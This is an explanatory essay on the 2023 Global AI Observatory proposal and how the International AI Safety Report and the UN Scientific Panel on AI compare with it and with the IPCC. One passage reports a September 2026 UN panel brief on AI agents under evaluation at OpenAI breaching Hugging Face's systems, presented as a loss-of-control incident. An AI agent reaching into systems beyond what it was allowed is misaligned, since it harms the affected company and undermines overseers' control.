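# The 2023 Global AI Observatory proposal and the search for an IPCC for AI

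## What did the 2023 proposal ask for, and why was the IPCC its model?

The Global AI Observatory (GAIO) is a proposed international body that would gather and interpret facts about artificial intelligence for the world's governments. Six researchers put the idea forward in July 2023, modeling it mainly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. Nobody has founded a body under the observatory's name, but two later efforts do part of the work proposed for it. The International AI Safety Report is a series of expert reviews that grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026.

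### How the IPCC works

Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the IPCC in 1988. It reviews published climate research rather than conducting its own, and produces scientific assessments of what scientists know, how confident they are, and where they disagree. Thousands of experts produce a full assessment every five to seven years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* (2008).

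Governments are involved in an IPCC report from the start. Under the procedure in the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, they and a set of observer organisations nominate experts, some of whom meet to draft an outline. The member governments, meeting as the Panel, then decide whether the report should go ahead and set its scope, schedule and budget. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes this stage as the governments' opportunity to define the report's mandate and suggest questions that matter for policy. Governments also scrutinise the outline's terminology, some of which becomes controversial before anyone has written a chapter.

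The same governments and organisations nominate authors. The Bureau, a board of scientists the governments elect, chooses among them for expertise and for a balance of regions, sexes, and new and experienced authors. The authors write a first draft, which outside experts sign up to review. A second draft goes to experts and governments at the same time, with a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, a short digest of the main findings. Authors must consider every comment, and the Sixth Assessment Report received 206,478, according to an IPCC (2024) factsheet.

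The last step is approval, in which delegates and scientists go through the summary line by line until they agree on all of it, while the authors check that each change still fits the underlying chapters. Governments don't negotiate the wording of the chapters, but "accept" them as a comprehensive and balanced account. A second IPCC (2024) factsheet describes the whole procedure as a dialogue between the people who will use the report and the people who write it. The IPCC appeals to people who work on AI largely because a government that has agreed to every line of a summary finds it awkward to dismiss the science afterwards. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, advised the UN to consider periodic scientific reports on AI with deep involvement from member states, because such involvement lends political legitimacy to scientific conclusions.

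The drawback is that governments can also stall the work. At the IPCC's October meeting in Addis Ababa, they failed for the sixth time running to agree when the three main parts of the next assessment should appear, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Some want all three in time for a UN stocktake of climate action in 2028. Others, with India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal, want the parts on impacts and mitigation published afterwards. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put the timetable off again, to a meeting in Singapore in March. Four timetables are under consideration. Even the quickest of those listed in Bomzan's *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (2026) would leave about three years between the choice of authors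 and the last of the three reports.

### Earlier calls for an IPCC for AI

By 2023 the idea of copying the IPCC for AI was five years old. President Macron of France proposed an intergovernmental panel in March 2018, according to Miailhe (2018), in *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence*. That June, France and Canada asked more vaguely for "an international study group" in the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In December the Prime Minister of Canada announced a mandate for an International Panel on AI, which would write reports and assessments at its members' request. Miailhe welcomed the plan but warned that critics had faulted the IPCC for handling uncertainty imprecisely, a problem that any AI panel would inherit. Kemp, Cihon and colleagues, in *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, wanted assessments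 every three years, with quick ones on special issues in between, and hoped that the Canadian-French panel would become truly intergovernmental. In Switzerland, foraus' *Making Sense of AI* (2019) proposed the IPCC as a model for closing gaps in AI governance, such as the monitoring and forecasting of technical progress. A little over a year after the December announcement, WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* reported that the panel had been renamed the Global Partnership on AI and had not yet started, and that the United States was the only G7 country outside it. The partnership started in 2020 with the United States as a member, and the FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members* traces it directly to the 2018 Canada-France statement.

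### The authors and their three versions

The fullest text of the GAIO proposal is *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023). The Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a nonprofit unconnected with the Carnegie Endowment, published it on 6 July. Geoff Mulgan is a professor of collective intelligence and public policy at University College London, and Thomas Malone directs the Center for Collective Intelligence at MIT. Joshua Tan came from the Metagovernance Project and Lewis Hammond from the Cooperative AI Foundation. The other two, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, had founded the Collective Intelligence Project with Jasmine Wang. At its launch, the three founders called it an incubator for new ways of governing transformative technology, and used "collective intelligence" to mean the tools and institutions that help a group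 decide and act together. The phrase is prominent in the GAIO proposal, probably because so many of its authors work in the field.

There are two more versions of the proposal, with important differences. All six authors also signed *The world needs a global AI observatory*, by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, an undated article on the website of MIT's business school. This article lists four tasks instead of six and omits the remark that the observatory must work far faster than the IPCC. It calls creating the observatory "the most feasible step", which is bolder than the Carnegie Council text's "plausible" step.

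Only Mulgan and Siddarth have the byline in the magazine *Noema*, where a closing note thanks the group behind "the first version". The article (Mulgan and Siddarth, 2023) keeps all six tasks and adds a description of AI governance as a cube with hundreds of cells, one for each combination of harm, field and type of response. Mulgan and Siddarth also forecast that the world will create many kinds of AI regulator. The observatory would inform those regulators, and Mulgan does not expect it to replace them. The *Noema* page carries no date either, but the article was available in Portuguese by 11 July, so the three versions were probably published within the same few weeks.

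None of the texts mentions the Global Partnership on AI. According to the Carnegie Council text, "no institutions exist to advise the world" on AI's risks and opportunities. This is a harsh judgment of the Partnership, which two governments had first conceived as an IPCC for AI.

### The six tasks

Much of the proposal concerns records that did not yet exist. Mulgan and colleagues wanted a global database of incidents in which AI systems had serious real-world consequences, with reports in a standard form. Each report would describe the system's purpose and use, and how its developers had trained and evaluated it. Their main example was that AI might help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Mulgan and Siddarth added a more ordinary example, Rotterdam's trouble with an algorithm for welfare payments. A common format would let countries coordinate, and Mulgan and colleagues hoped it would also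 make governments less likely to misread one another in an AI arms race.

The observatory would also keep a registry of the most important AI systems alongside the database. The authors proposed to measure importance by the number of people affected, the hours people spend with a system, and the stakes. These measures suggest that they were worried about systems already in use. A welfare algorithm or a social media feed would rank high, while an unreleased laboratory model with no users would score zero on the first two, however capable it was. The authors wrote that Singapore already had a registry and that the British government was considering one. Ideally, they added, the observatory would also set rules for access to models so that outsiders could examine them.

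The observatory would also pool basic data on the industry, such as spending, geography, fields and uses. Many sources existed, but nobody had combined them in an accessible form, and investment remained especially opaque.

Working groups would then interpret the evidence on labour markets, education, the media and health care, and make forecasts, for instance of how large language models (the technology behind chatbots) would affect jobs and skills. The proposal asked for measures of benefit, including the economic value of AI products, and of harm, including the effects of AI-driven social media on mental health and political polarisation. An annual report would draw this work together and set out options for governments. It would include a rolling programme of predictions and scenarios, mostly about technologies likely to reach the market within two to three years, and could build on Stanford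 University's yearly AI Index.

The observatory's remaining task was to help with policy. Under the proposal, it could offer governments options for regulation and possibly help with legislation, in the form of model laws that each country would adapt. The proposal cited as precedents the International Atomic Energy Agency and Co-Develop, which promotes shared digital infrastructure.

Only the working groups and the annual report closely resemble the IPCC. The database, the registry and the pooled statistics would require the observatory to collect raw facts, which the IPCC leaves to others. In climate terms, the proposal combined the IPCC with something like the World Meteorological Organization, which monitors the weather and shares the data.

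A panel that only reviews published research needs research to review, and companies hold much of the evidence about AI. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that industry produced 51 notable models in 2023 and universities produced 15. The literature review *International AI Institutions* cites Bak-Coleman and others, who expected a panel on digital technology to have a much harder time than the IPCC because researchers often cannot get the data. It also cites an objection from Roberts that applies to any plan for an IPCC for AI: the IPCC followed almost two decades of multilateral assessments, and AI had nothing comparable to build on. The GAIO's record-keeping tasks partly address the lack of data, provided companies and governments hand over the records, but they do little to make up for the lack of earlier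 assessments.

### Where the design leaves the IPCC behind

Mulgan and colleagues acknowledged that the observatory would have to differ from the IPCC. It would need to assess new developments far faster. ChatGPT did not exist three years before they wrote, so an assessment on the IPCC's schedule would have missed it. They wanted to use collective intelligence methods to gather contributions from thousands of scientists and citizens and spot new capabilities as they emerged. They also suggested incentives for whistleblowers, modeled on the US government's rewards for employees who report illegal or harmful conduct. The IPCC has no need for such a scheme, because climate scientists publish their findings. Mulgan and colleagues did not explain how an observatory without legal powers would pay or protect its informants.

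The plan for membership followed the IPCC more closely than other parts of the proposal did, though less closely than its wording suggests. Members would nominate contributors "as with the IPCC", taking into account expertise, range of disciplines and global representation, with as much openness as possible about conflicts of interest. But while the IPCC's members are all governments, the observatory would admit scientific bodies and universities as well, and would have formal links to organisations such as UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and the International Science Council.

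None of the three versions specifies who would approve the annual report. Mulgan and colleagues wanted "a comparable legitimacy to the IPCC". The IPCC gets much of its legitimacy from the line-by-line approval session, but that session and the rounds of review before it are also much of the reason an assessment takes years. A yearly report could not go through the same process. Mulgan and Siddarth came closest to an answer when they wrote that much of the observatory's legitimacy would come from the quality of its work. Perhaps it would, but that kind of reputation takes time to earn, and it doesn't commit any government to the findings. The Carnegie Endowment later made the more general point that including more participants brings political support but slows the process, while a preference for peer-reviewed research excludes the most current information, which companies hold. It concluded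 that several efforts should share the work.

The GAIO proposal warned that "the greatest risk now" was "multiple unconnected efforts, none of which achieve sufficient traction". It said the UN had already created many committees and panels on digital technology, "often with grand titles", to little effect. It also listed other obstacles: businesses and AI developers distrusted government involvement, politicians hesitated to confront large companies that might cut their citizens off from popular services, and "wild claims of existential risk" had distracted politicians and the press. The observatory would have to win over the United States, China, Britain, the European Union and India, among others, and the proposal predicted that these powers would want different things from regulation. It argued for cooperation on the grounds that no country gains from out-of-control AI, just as none gains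 from an out-of-control pathogen. It did not mention a budget or a host institution.

### Facts, prescriptions and model laws

The authors promised "a sharp focus on facts and analysis more than prescription", with prescription left to governments. Their offer of model laws to those governments is in tension with that promise.

Offering only policy options would not depart from the IPCC's model. The IPCC assesses options for slowing climate change and still describes the questions it addresses as policy-neutral. It can do so because it reports what each option is likely to achieve and leaves the choice to others. A model law is different because somebody has to decide what it forbids, and governments disagree about what to forbid in AI. The proposal's own example was that China had recently proposed banning language models with content that "subverts state power", while the United States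 would probably want maximum freedom. A single draft could hardly serve both. A set of alternative drafts might, and the proposal did mention adapting the laws to different contexts. Even so, a government that disliked the drafts would have a motive to dispute the incident figures from the same office.

The rules for access to models are arguably even more prescriptive, since they would bind companies directly or ask governments to bind them. The authors hedged both items, using "could" for the laws and "ideally" for the access rules. They dropped both from the version for MIT's business school and gave the text that followed the heading "A focus on facts rather than prescriptions". They did not say whether they made the cut on principle or to save space. The resulting four-task observatory is a more coherent design, but it would be less useful to a country without the staff to draft its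 own AI law.

Another option is to give the two jobs to different bodies, as *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023) does. The Carnegie Council developed this framework with the engineers' association IEEE. Its five parts are a "Global AI Observatory", a neutral technical organisation to identify the most widely accepted standards and legal frameworks, a body with limited powers of enforcement, a toolbox for certifying AI systems, and free technical tools for auditing them. Most prescription would therefore happen outside the observatory, which would publish an annual report and keep four registries covering adverse incidents, new and expected applications, the testing and deployment history of systems, and the origins of data, code and models. The framework argues that a new global body would take time to set up, so an existing neutral organisation could run the observatory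 straight away.

The relationship between the two observatories is not quite clear. They share a name, an annual report and a horizon of two to three years, and some of the wording is nearly identical. The framework also draws on ideas from the June workshops, in which Mulgan took part. *International AI Institutions* says the six authors "since incorporated" their proposal into the framework, but the Council dated the framework 5 July, a day before the proposal. The framework may have drawn on an earlier draft of the GAIO, or both may have come out of the same conversations.

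### A narrower panel: October 2023

The third plan that year came from people much closer to the AI industry and to power. On 19 October, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023) called for an International Panel on AI Safety. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote the article for the *Financial Times* with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Eight days later, the Carnegie Endowment published a list of design principles in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was one of the seven signatories.

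Suleyman and Schmidt valued a different feature of the IPCC. They saw its great merit as avoiding conflicts of interest by staying out of primary research and policy proposals. The panel that Suleyman and six colleagues proposed would report on what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and what dangers follow, and would leave all other subjects to other forums. It would not cover model laws, or jobs, schools and the media, which took up a whole task in the GAIO. Computer scientists would run the panel "rather than political appointees or diplomats", so it would lack the negotiated approval that ties governments to the IPCC's findings. It would synthesize existing research, except that it would help produce measures of AI progress where agreed ones were missing.

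The two plans also differ over how to get information from companies. Mulgan and colleagues proposed a registry, rules for access and rewards for whistleblowers, all of which assume that companies would be reluctant to share information. Suleyman and colleagues proposed to protect corporate intellectual property so that companies would feel comfortable sharing in detail. Their plan was easier to start because it needed no new powers and, by their own estimate, little money. But the panel would learn only what the companies chose to show it. This would be a bigger problem for a record of accidents than for a general picture of capabilities, which outsiders can partly test for themselves.

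Suleyman and Schmidt aimed their proposal at the AI safety summit that Britain was about to hold. Neither they nor the seven signatories mentioned the observatory that Mulgan's group had proposed three months earlier.

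## How does the International AI Safety Report compare with the proposal?

On 2 November 2023, two weeks after Suleyman and Schmidt's article appeared, Britain announced at the Bletchley Park summit that it had commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair a "State of the Science" report on the most advanced AI. The countries at the summit agreed to support it, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, from Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, describes a narrow remit. The report would summarise the best existing research and identify priorities for more, but make no policy recommendations. This is much closer to the panel that Suleyman and his co-signatories had just proposed than to the GAIO, though two weeks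 left very little time for their proposal to influence the report's remit.

The series has five publications so far. An interim report, with Britain's AI Safety Institute as its secretariat, came out in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul. The first full report followed on 29 January 2025, and Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) describes it as inspired by the IPCC. Two shorter "key updates" appeared in October and November 2025, and the second full report on 3 February 2026. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says future reports will appear on the series' own website, but as of early December 2026 there seems to be no public announcement of a third edition, another key update or a new host.

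### How the report is made

More than 30 people write the report, under Bengio, two lead writers and several chapter leads. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to a group of senior researchers, to companies and civil society organisations, and to the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations. The Panel gives only technical feedback. The writers consider all the comments and use them "where appropriate", with full discretion over the content. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it. According to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, the secretariat is based in the UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. Mila supplies some of the secretariat's staff.

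For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated members of the Panel, and over 100 experts contributed in all. The edition has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to a paper about it by the British research institute BISI, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The informal reviewers included Lewis Hammond, one of the GAIO proposal's six authors, and Tino Cuéllar, one of Suleyman's co-signatories.

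In the February 2026 report, for example, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They also found that cases of people using AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images were well documented, but that there was little systematic data on how common or serious they were. A review of existing research can't fill that gap, which is partly why Mulgan's group wanted an incident database.

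### A smaller subject

The report covers much less of AI than the observatory would have. It deals only with general-purpose systems, which can do many kinds of task, so it would not cover Rotterdam's welfare algorithm. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), the Carnegie Endowment paper behind the advice to the UN described earlier, objected that this scope leaves out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already have large effects on society.

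The report also concentrates on risks, while the GAIO would have measured benefits as well. Ireland's representative on the advisory panel added a short dissent to the interim report, calling its general tone "excessively negative".

The 2026 edition is narrower still. It covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. The scope was narrowed partly to complement the UN Scientific Panel. The 2026 edition keeps a chapter on labour markets, so it still covers at least one subject of the GAIO's working groups.

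The GAIO was to publish a rolling programme of predictions and scenarios, and the second edition moved towards this by using research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to describe how AI might develop by 2030. That is a longer horizon than the two to three years that Mulgan and colleagues had in mind. Progress could stall, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

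### Faster than a yearly report

The interim report appeared six months after it was commissioned. According to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, governments took almost ten years to set up the IPCC, counting from a scientific meeting in Austria in 1980, and the IPCC's first report came two years after that.

Even a yearly report turned out to be too slow to give governments a good picture of what AI could do. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they published the first key update in October 2025. When the full report came out that January, reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were new and their implications were uncertain. By October, every major developer of general-purpose models was training them to reason. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam,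 a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25%.

The Australian Government's *Second key update* (25 November 2025) covers technical safeguards and risk management. According to the press release in AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the number of companies with frameworks for managing AI risks more than doubled during 2025, but how well the frameworks worked remained uncertain.

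These updates support the GAIO proposal's claim that an AI assessment must work far faster than the IPCC. They also suggest that the proposal's own annual report would have needed supplements. The writers could publish the updates at short notice largely because no government had to approve the text. But the two updates came out within two months of each other, and apparently none has followed in the ten months since the second edition, so they may have been a single burst rather than the start of a regular service. The GAIO proposal called for something more continuous and open to the public, whereas the interim report had no means of taking in the public's views.

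### What governments control

Members of the GAIO would have nominated its contributors. For the safety report, governments nominate advisers, who comment on the text but don't write it. Britain picked the chair and, as Pouget and colleagues complained, set the procedures on its own. No government approves the report, and the 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. Mulgan's group never specified who would approve the observatory's annual report, so the safety report is a useful trial of one option, leaving approval to the scientists.

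The United States strained this arrangement somewhat in early 2026. The 2025 edition had named the US Department of Commerce, but the United States is not on the list of countries with nominees on the 2026 panel. Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. It gave no public reason. It may have disliked the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international commitments more generally, having left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January.

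An unhappy government can hold up an IPCC summary for days, but the safety report came out in time for the Delhi summit it was meant to inform. Researchers at American universities helped write it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the 18 companies that reviewed it. The scientists' independence therefore protected the report. It also made it easy for the American government to leave, because that government had never agreed to any particular sentence and had nothing to retract. Of the five powers that the GAIO proposal was most meant to win over, the 2026 edition had nominees from China, Britain, the European Union and India, but none from the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

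The series also lacks a permanent home. Its initial mandate was for one year, and Pouget and colleagues wanted its successor to have long-term resources, a lasting mandate and probably an international organisation as its secretariat. They assessed three possible hosts:

- The network of national AI safety institutes had the closest links to advanced AI research, but it then consisted of ten countries and the EU, without China.
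- The OECD had long experience of producing yearly technical reports. Its 38 members are mostly wealthy, however, and it was unlikely to include China as an equal partner.
- The International Science Council, a non-governmental organisation that brings scientific bodies together, was more independent and more inclusive, but often had to raise money project by project.

None of them has taken over. Britain still provides the secretariat and owns the copyright in the 2026 edition, so the series depends heavily on one government's continued interest.

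### The evidence that companies hold

The IPCC can rely mostly on public and academic research. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* reports that industry controls most of the data about AI's effects, and that a review of major developers found they publish almost none of it. Hadrien Pouget wrote the article for the OECD's AI policy site and also co-led the Carnegie paper, so the article is not independent support for that paper. The article adds that expertise has also shifted toward industry. In 2011, 42% of people with new AI doctorates stayed in academia. By 2022, fewer than 20% did, and over 70% went into industry.

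The International AI Safety Report has no good way to obtain information that AI companies keep private, so some of its findings depend on what companies have decided to disclose. The interim edition used only published sources and had no mechanism for including confidential company data. Companies now review drafts, but they can do so without opening their records. In the 2026 edition, for example, evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks came from AI companies' own security analyses.

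The discussion of biological weapons has the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each released models with extra protections in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make such weapons. These statements are informative, since companies don't usually disclose such doubts about their own products, but outsiders would need the underlying test results to judge how serious the danger was.

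Pouget and colleagues proposed that trusted intermediaries should collect sensitive data from companies, then filter, combine and anonymise it before publication. Governments could encourage accurate answers by requiring companies to report and legally protecting those that do. One participant in the workshop behind the paper said companies were already interested in taking part. The idea falls between the willing cooperation that Suleyman's group counted on and the registry and whistleblower rewards that Mulgan's group wanted.

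### One assessment or two?

The same paper argues that the world needs two assessments, because no single one could satisfy everyone who would have to use it. A report limited to the dangers of advanced AI would frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology, which Pouget and his co-authors thought might include China and France. A broader report would take longer and give governments more to disagree about, and countries such as Britain and the United States might fear that it diluted the discussion of risk. Drafting a report jointly with governments wins their support, but it also lets them skew the findings, especially where the science is uncertain.

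The UN would therefore run a broad assessment over several years, with scientists and governments writing it together as in the IPCC. Independent scientists outside the UN would publish a technical report on advanced AI at least once a year. The UN could formally request the yearly report to use in its own assessment, and the two bodies could share advisers or staff, but neither would have to wait for the other. The paper's precedent is the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned. The review influenced the UN's climate work without being formally linked to it.

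The GAIO proposal warned about "multiple unconnected efforts" that had little influence. The safety report and the UN Scientific Panel's report could avoid both faults if they agreed on a division of labour, and there is some sign of one. The 2026 safety report dropped several subjects, partly to complement the UN panel. The UN also has a nominee among the safety report's advisers, and Bengio co-chairs the UN panel.

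The UN has not kept to the slower role. Its panel consists of independent experts, and it released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five months after the General Assembly appointed its members. The seven domains listed in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) are as broad as Pouget and his colleagues wanted. But in September the panel also issued a brief on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) presents the brief as an assessment of how humans might lose control of AI. The two-report plan assigned quick technical judgments on dangers from advanced AI to the other body.

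The case for two reports is weaker as a result. That case depended on the UN being slow, mainly because governments would help draft its report. With independent experts, the UN has been fast, but it has also given up much of the political commitment that joint drafting was supposed to produce. The two efforts are now more likely to duplicate each other than to become disconnected. If the safety report has no third edition, the UN panel is the obvious body to take over its work. Pouget and his co-authors thought a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable choice if the world could sustain only one.

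## How does the UN Scientific Panel compare with the proposal?

The UN Scientific Panel began as one of the recommendations of the High-Level Advisory Body that UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched in 2023 to propose ways of governing AI, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. In September 2024, the body's experts asked for a group modeled on the IPCC, as The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) reported. The same month, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they decided to create the panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting at which the panel would present its report.

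The member states took another eleven months to agree on the terms. The General Assembly adopted them by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. An open call for members then attracted more than 2,600 applications, as Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance* reported. Guterres recommended 40 people to the Assembly.

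### The vote of February 2026

The consensus did not extend to the panel's appointments. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the list by 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

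The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to regulate or stifle a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition. UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* gives the UN's usual answer, that the panel will neither set rules nor prescribe policy. This addresses the fear of regulation, but not the American view that the UN should have no role in this field at all. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote and repeated the bloc's demand for a fair say in how the world governs AI.

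The objection had less effect than it would have had on an observatory with governments as members, which the United States could have declined to join. The Assembly appoints individuals, so two American professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the panel despite their government's vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* also lists people from China, India, Britain and several EU countries, so all five powers that the GAIO proposal was most meant to win over have nationals on the panel.

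### Did the GAIO proposal influence the UN?

The UN certainly received the proposal. The Carnegie Council included the GAIO text in *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance*, its submission to the UN's technology envoy, published on 29 September 2023. The submission also contained the abstract of a paper by Wendell Wallach, Anka Reuel and Anja Kaspersen, who called for an observatory like the one Mulgan's group had described. The envoy, Amandeep Gill, now coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. Two UN agencies, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, had hosted the June workshops that Mulgan attended.

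All this shows that the idea reached people at the UN a year before the Advisory Body made its recommendation, but not that it caused the recommendation. By the time of the submission, Guterres had already proposed a high-level group on AI, and people had been discussing an IPCC for AI for five years. The resolution that created the panel refers only to earlier UN resolutions. It also contains none of the features that set the GAIO apart from other plans to copy the IPCC, such as the incident database and the registry. Some of these would probably appear if the UN had borrowed heavily from Mulgan and his colleagues. The panel would probably exist in much the same form if they had never written their proposal.

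### The terms

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the 40 members three-year terms. They serve in their personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or an employer. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and keep doing so if appointed. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing one. The first two are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

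The panel synthesizes existing research and publishes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus thematic briefs when it considers them necessary. On paper, it compares with its model, the IPCC, and with the GAIO as follows.

| | IPCC | GAIO as proposed | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Governments | Governments, scientific bodies, universities and others | 40 individual experts |
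| Choice of experts | Governments and observer organisations nominate, an elected Bureau chooses | Member organisations nominate | The Secretary-General recommends after an open call, the General Assembly appoints |
| Main report | Every five to seven years | Every year | Every year, plus briefs |
| Approval of findings | Governments approve the summary line by line | Not specified | The panel alone |
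| Collection of new data | No | Yes | No |
| Help with policy | Assesses options | Options, possibly model laws | Evidence only |

Governments therefore choose the panel's members but do not control or approve what they write. The co-chairs answer questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year. As with the International AI Safety Report, the scientists approve the text themselves, whereas the GAIO proposal left open who would approve it.

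Tony Oweke represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026), he wrote that developing countries had wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for political influence. Governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. The UN panel has to write its own rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval, whereas in the IPCC a plenary of all the member states decides them.

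Oweke worries that governments may ignore the findings of scientists who work in complete isolation from them, but also that too much government involvement would damage the science. Bengio explained the panel's separation from policy at the briefing that launched its first report. According to the UN transcript, he said that making recommendations would politicise the panel's work and pollute its ability to provide evidence, which is why the UN gave the evidence to the panel and the policy discussion to the Dialogue. This is a good defence of the panel's credibility, but it does less to address Oweke's worry, because a government that had no part in the report can still easily ignore it.

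The resolution also limits the panel to non-military AI, so the arms race, a concern in the GAIO proposal, is largely outside its scope. The secretariat must rely on the UN's existing resources and voluntary contributions, which donors must disclose. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's mandate during its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027, so the panel could lose that mandate before its first members' terms end in February 2029.

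### The preliminary report

The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. It held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Ressa said the members wrote the report in about a month and a half.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page lists the seven domains:

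- the science of AI and where it is heading
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

These cover all four subjects the GAIO proposal named for its working groups: labour markets, education, the media and health care.

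The report's central finding is what the panel calls an evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence to make sound decisions about AI, but the technology changes so fast that solid evidence may come too late to act on. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, for example, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The report's figures stop in May, which Ressa said already felt like a while ago.

The panel also found that a few countries and companies control the technology. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. Private companies produced 91% of that year's notable models. These models are of little use in most of the world's 7,000 languages. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous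 insecticides".

Like the GAIO, the panel set out to weigh benefits as well as harms. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease and saved thousands of them from preventable blindness, but only because a care network already existed to treat them. On jobs, the panel reported a fall of roughly 15% in the relative employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and effects close to zero in Danish data. It declined to draw a general conclusion. This gives countries without their own AI researchers a useful and honest account of where the evidence conflicts.

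Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had smoothed over its members' disagreements, although its mandate includes documenting them. Virginia Dignum had sat on the Advisory Body that recommended the panel. In the report, the panel states only that its members broadly agree and that none of them has to endorse every point. Ressa described the text as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", meaning the minimum that 40 scientists could all accept, which largely concedes the criticism. Such a minimum is useful to show to a sceptical government, but readers also need to know how many members would go further, and why the others would not.

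Tucker and his co-authors also objected that the panel warns against letting developers assess their own models but relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them. One of their examples, the estimate that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles every few months, is weak because it comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models and does not sell them. Their general point still holds, since the panel itself noted that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The GAIO's registry and access rules were meant to solve this problem.

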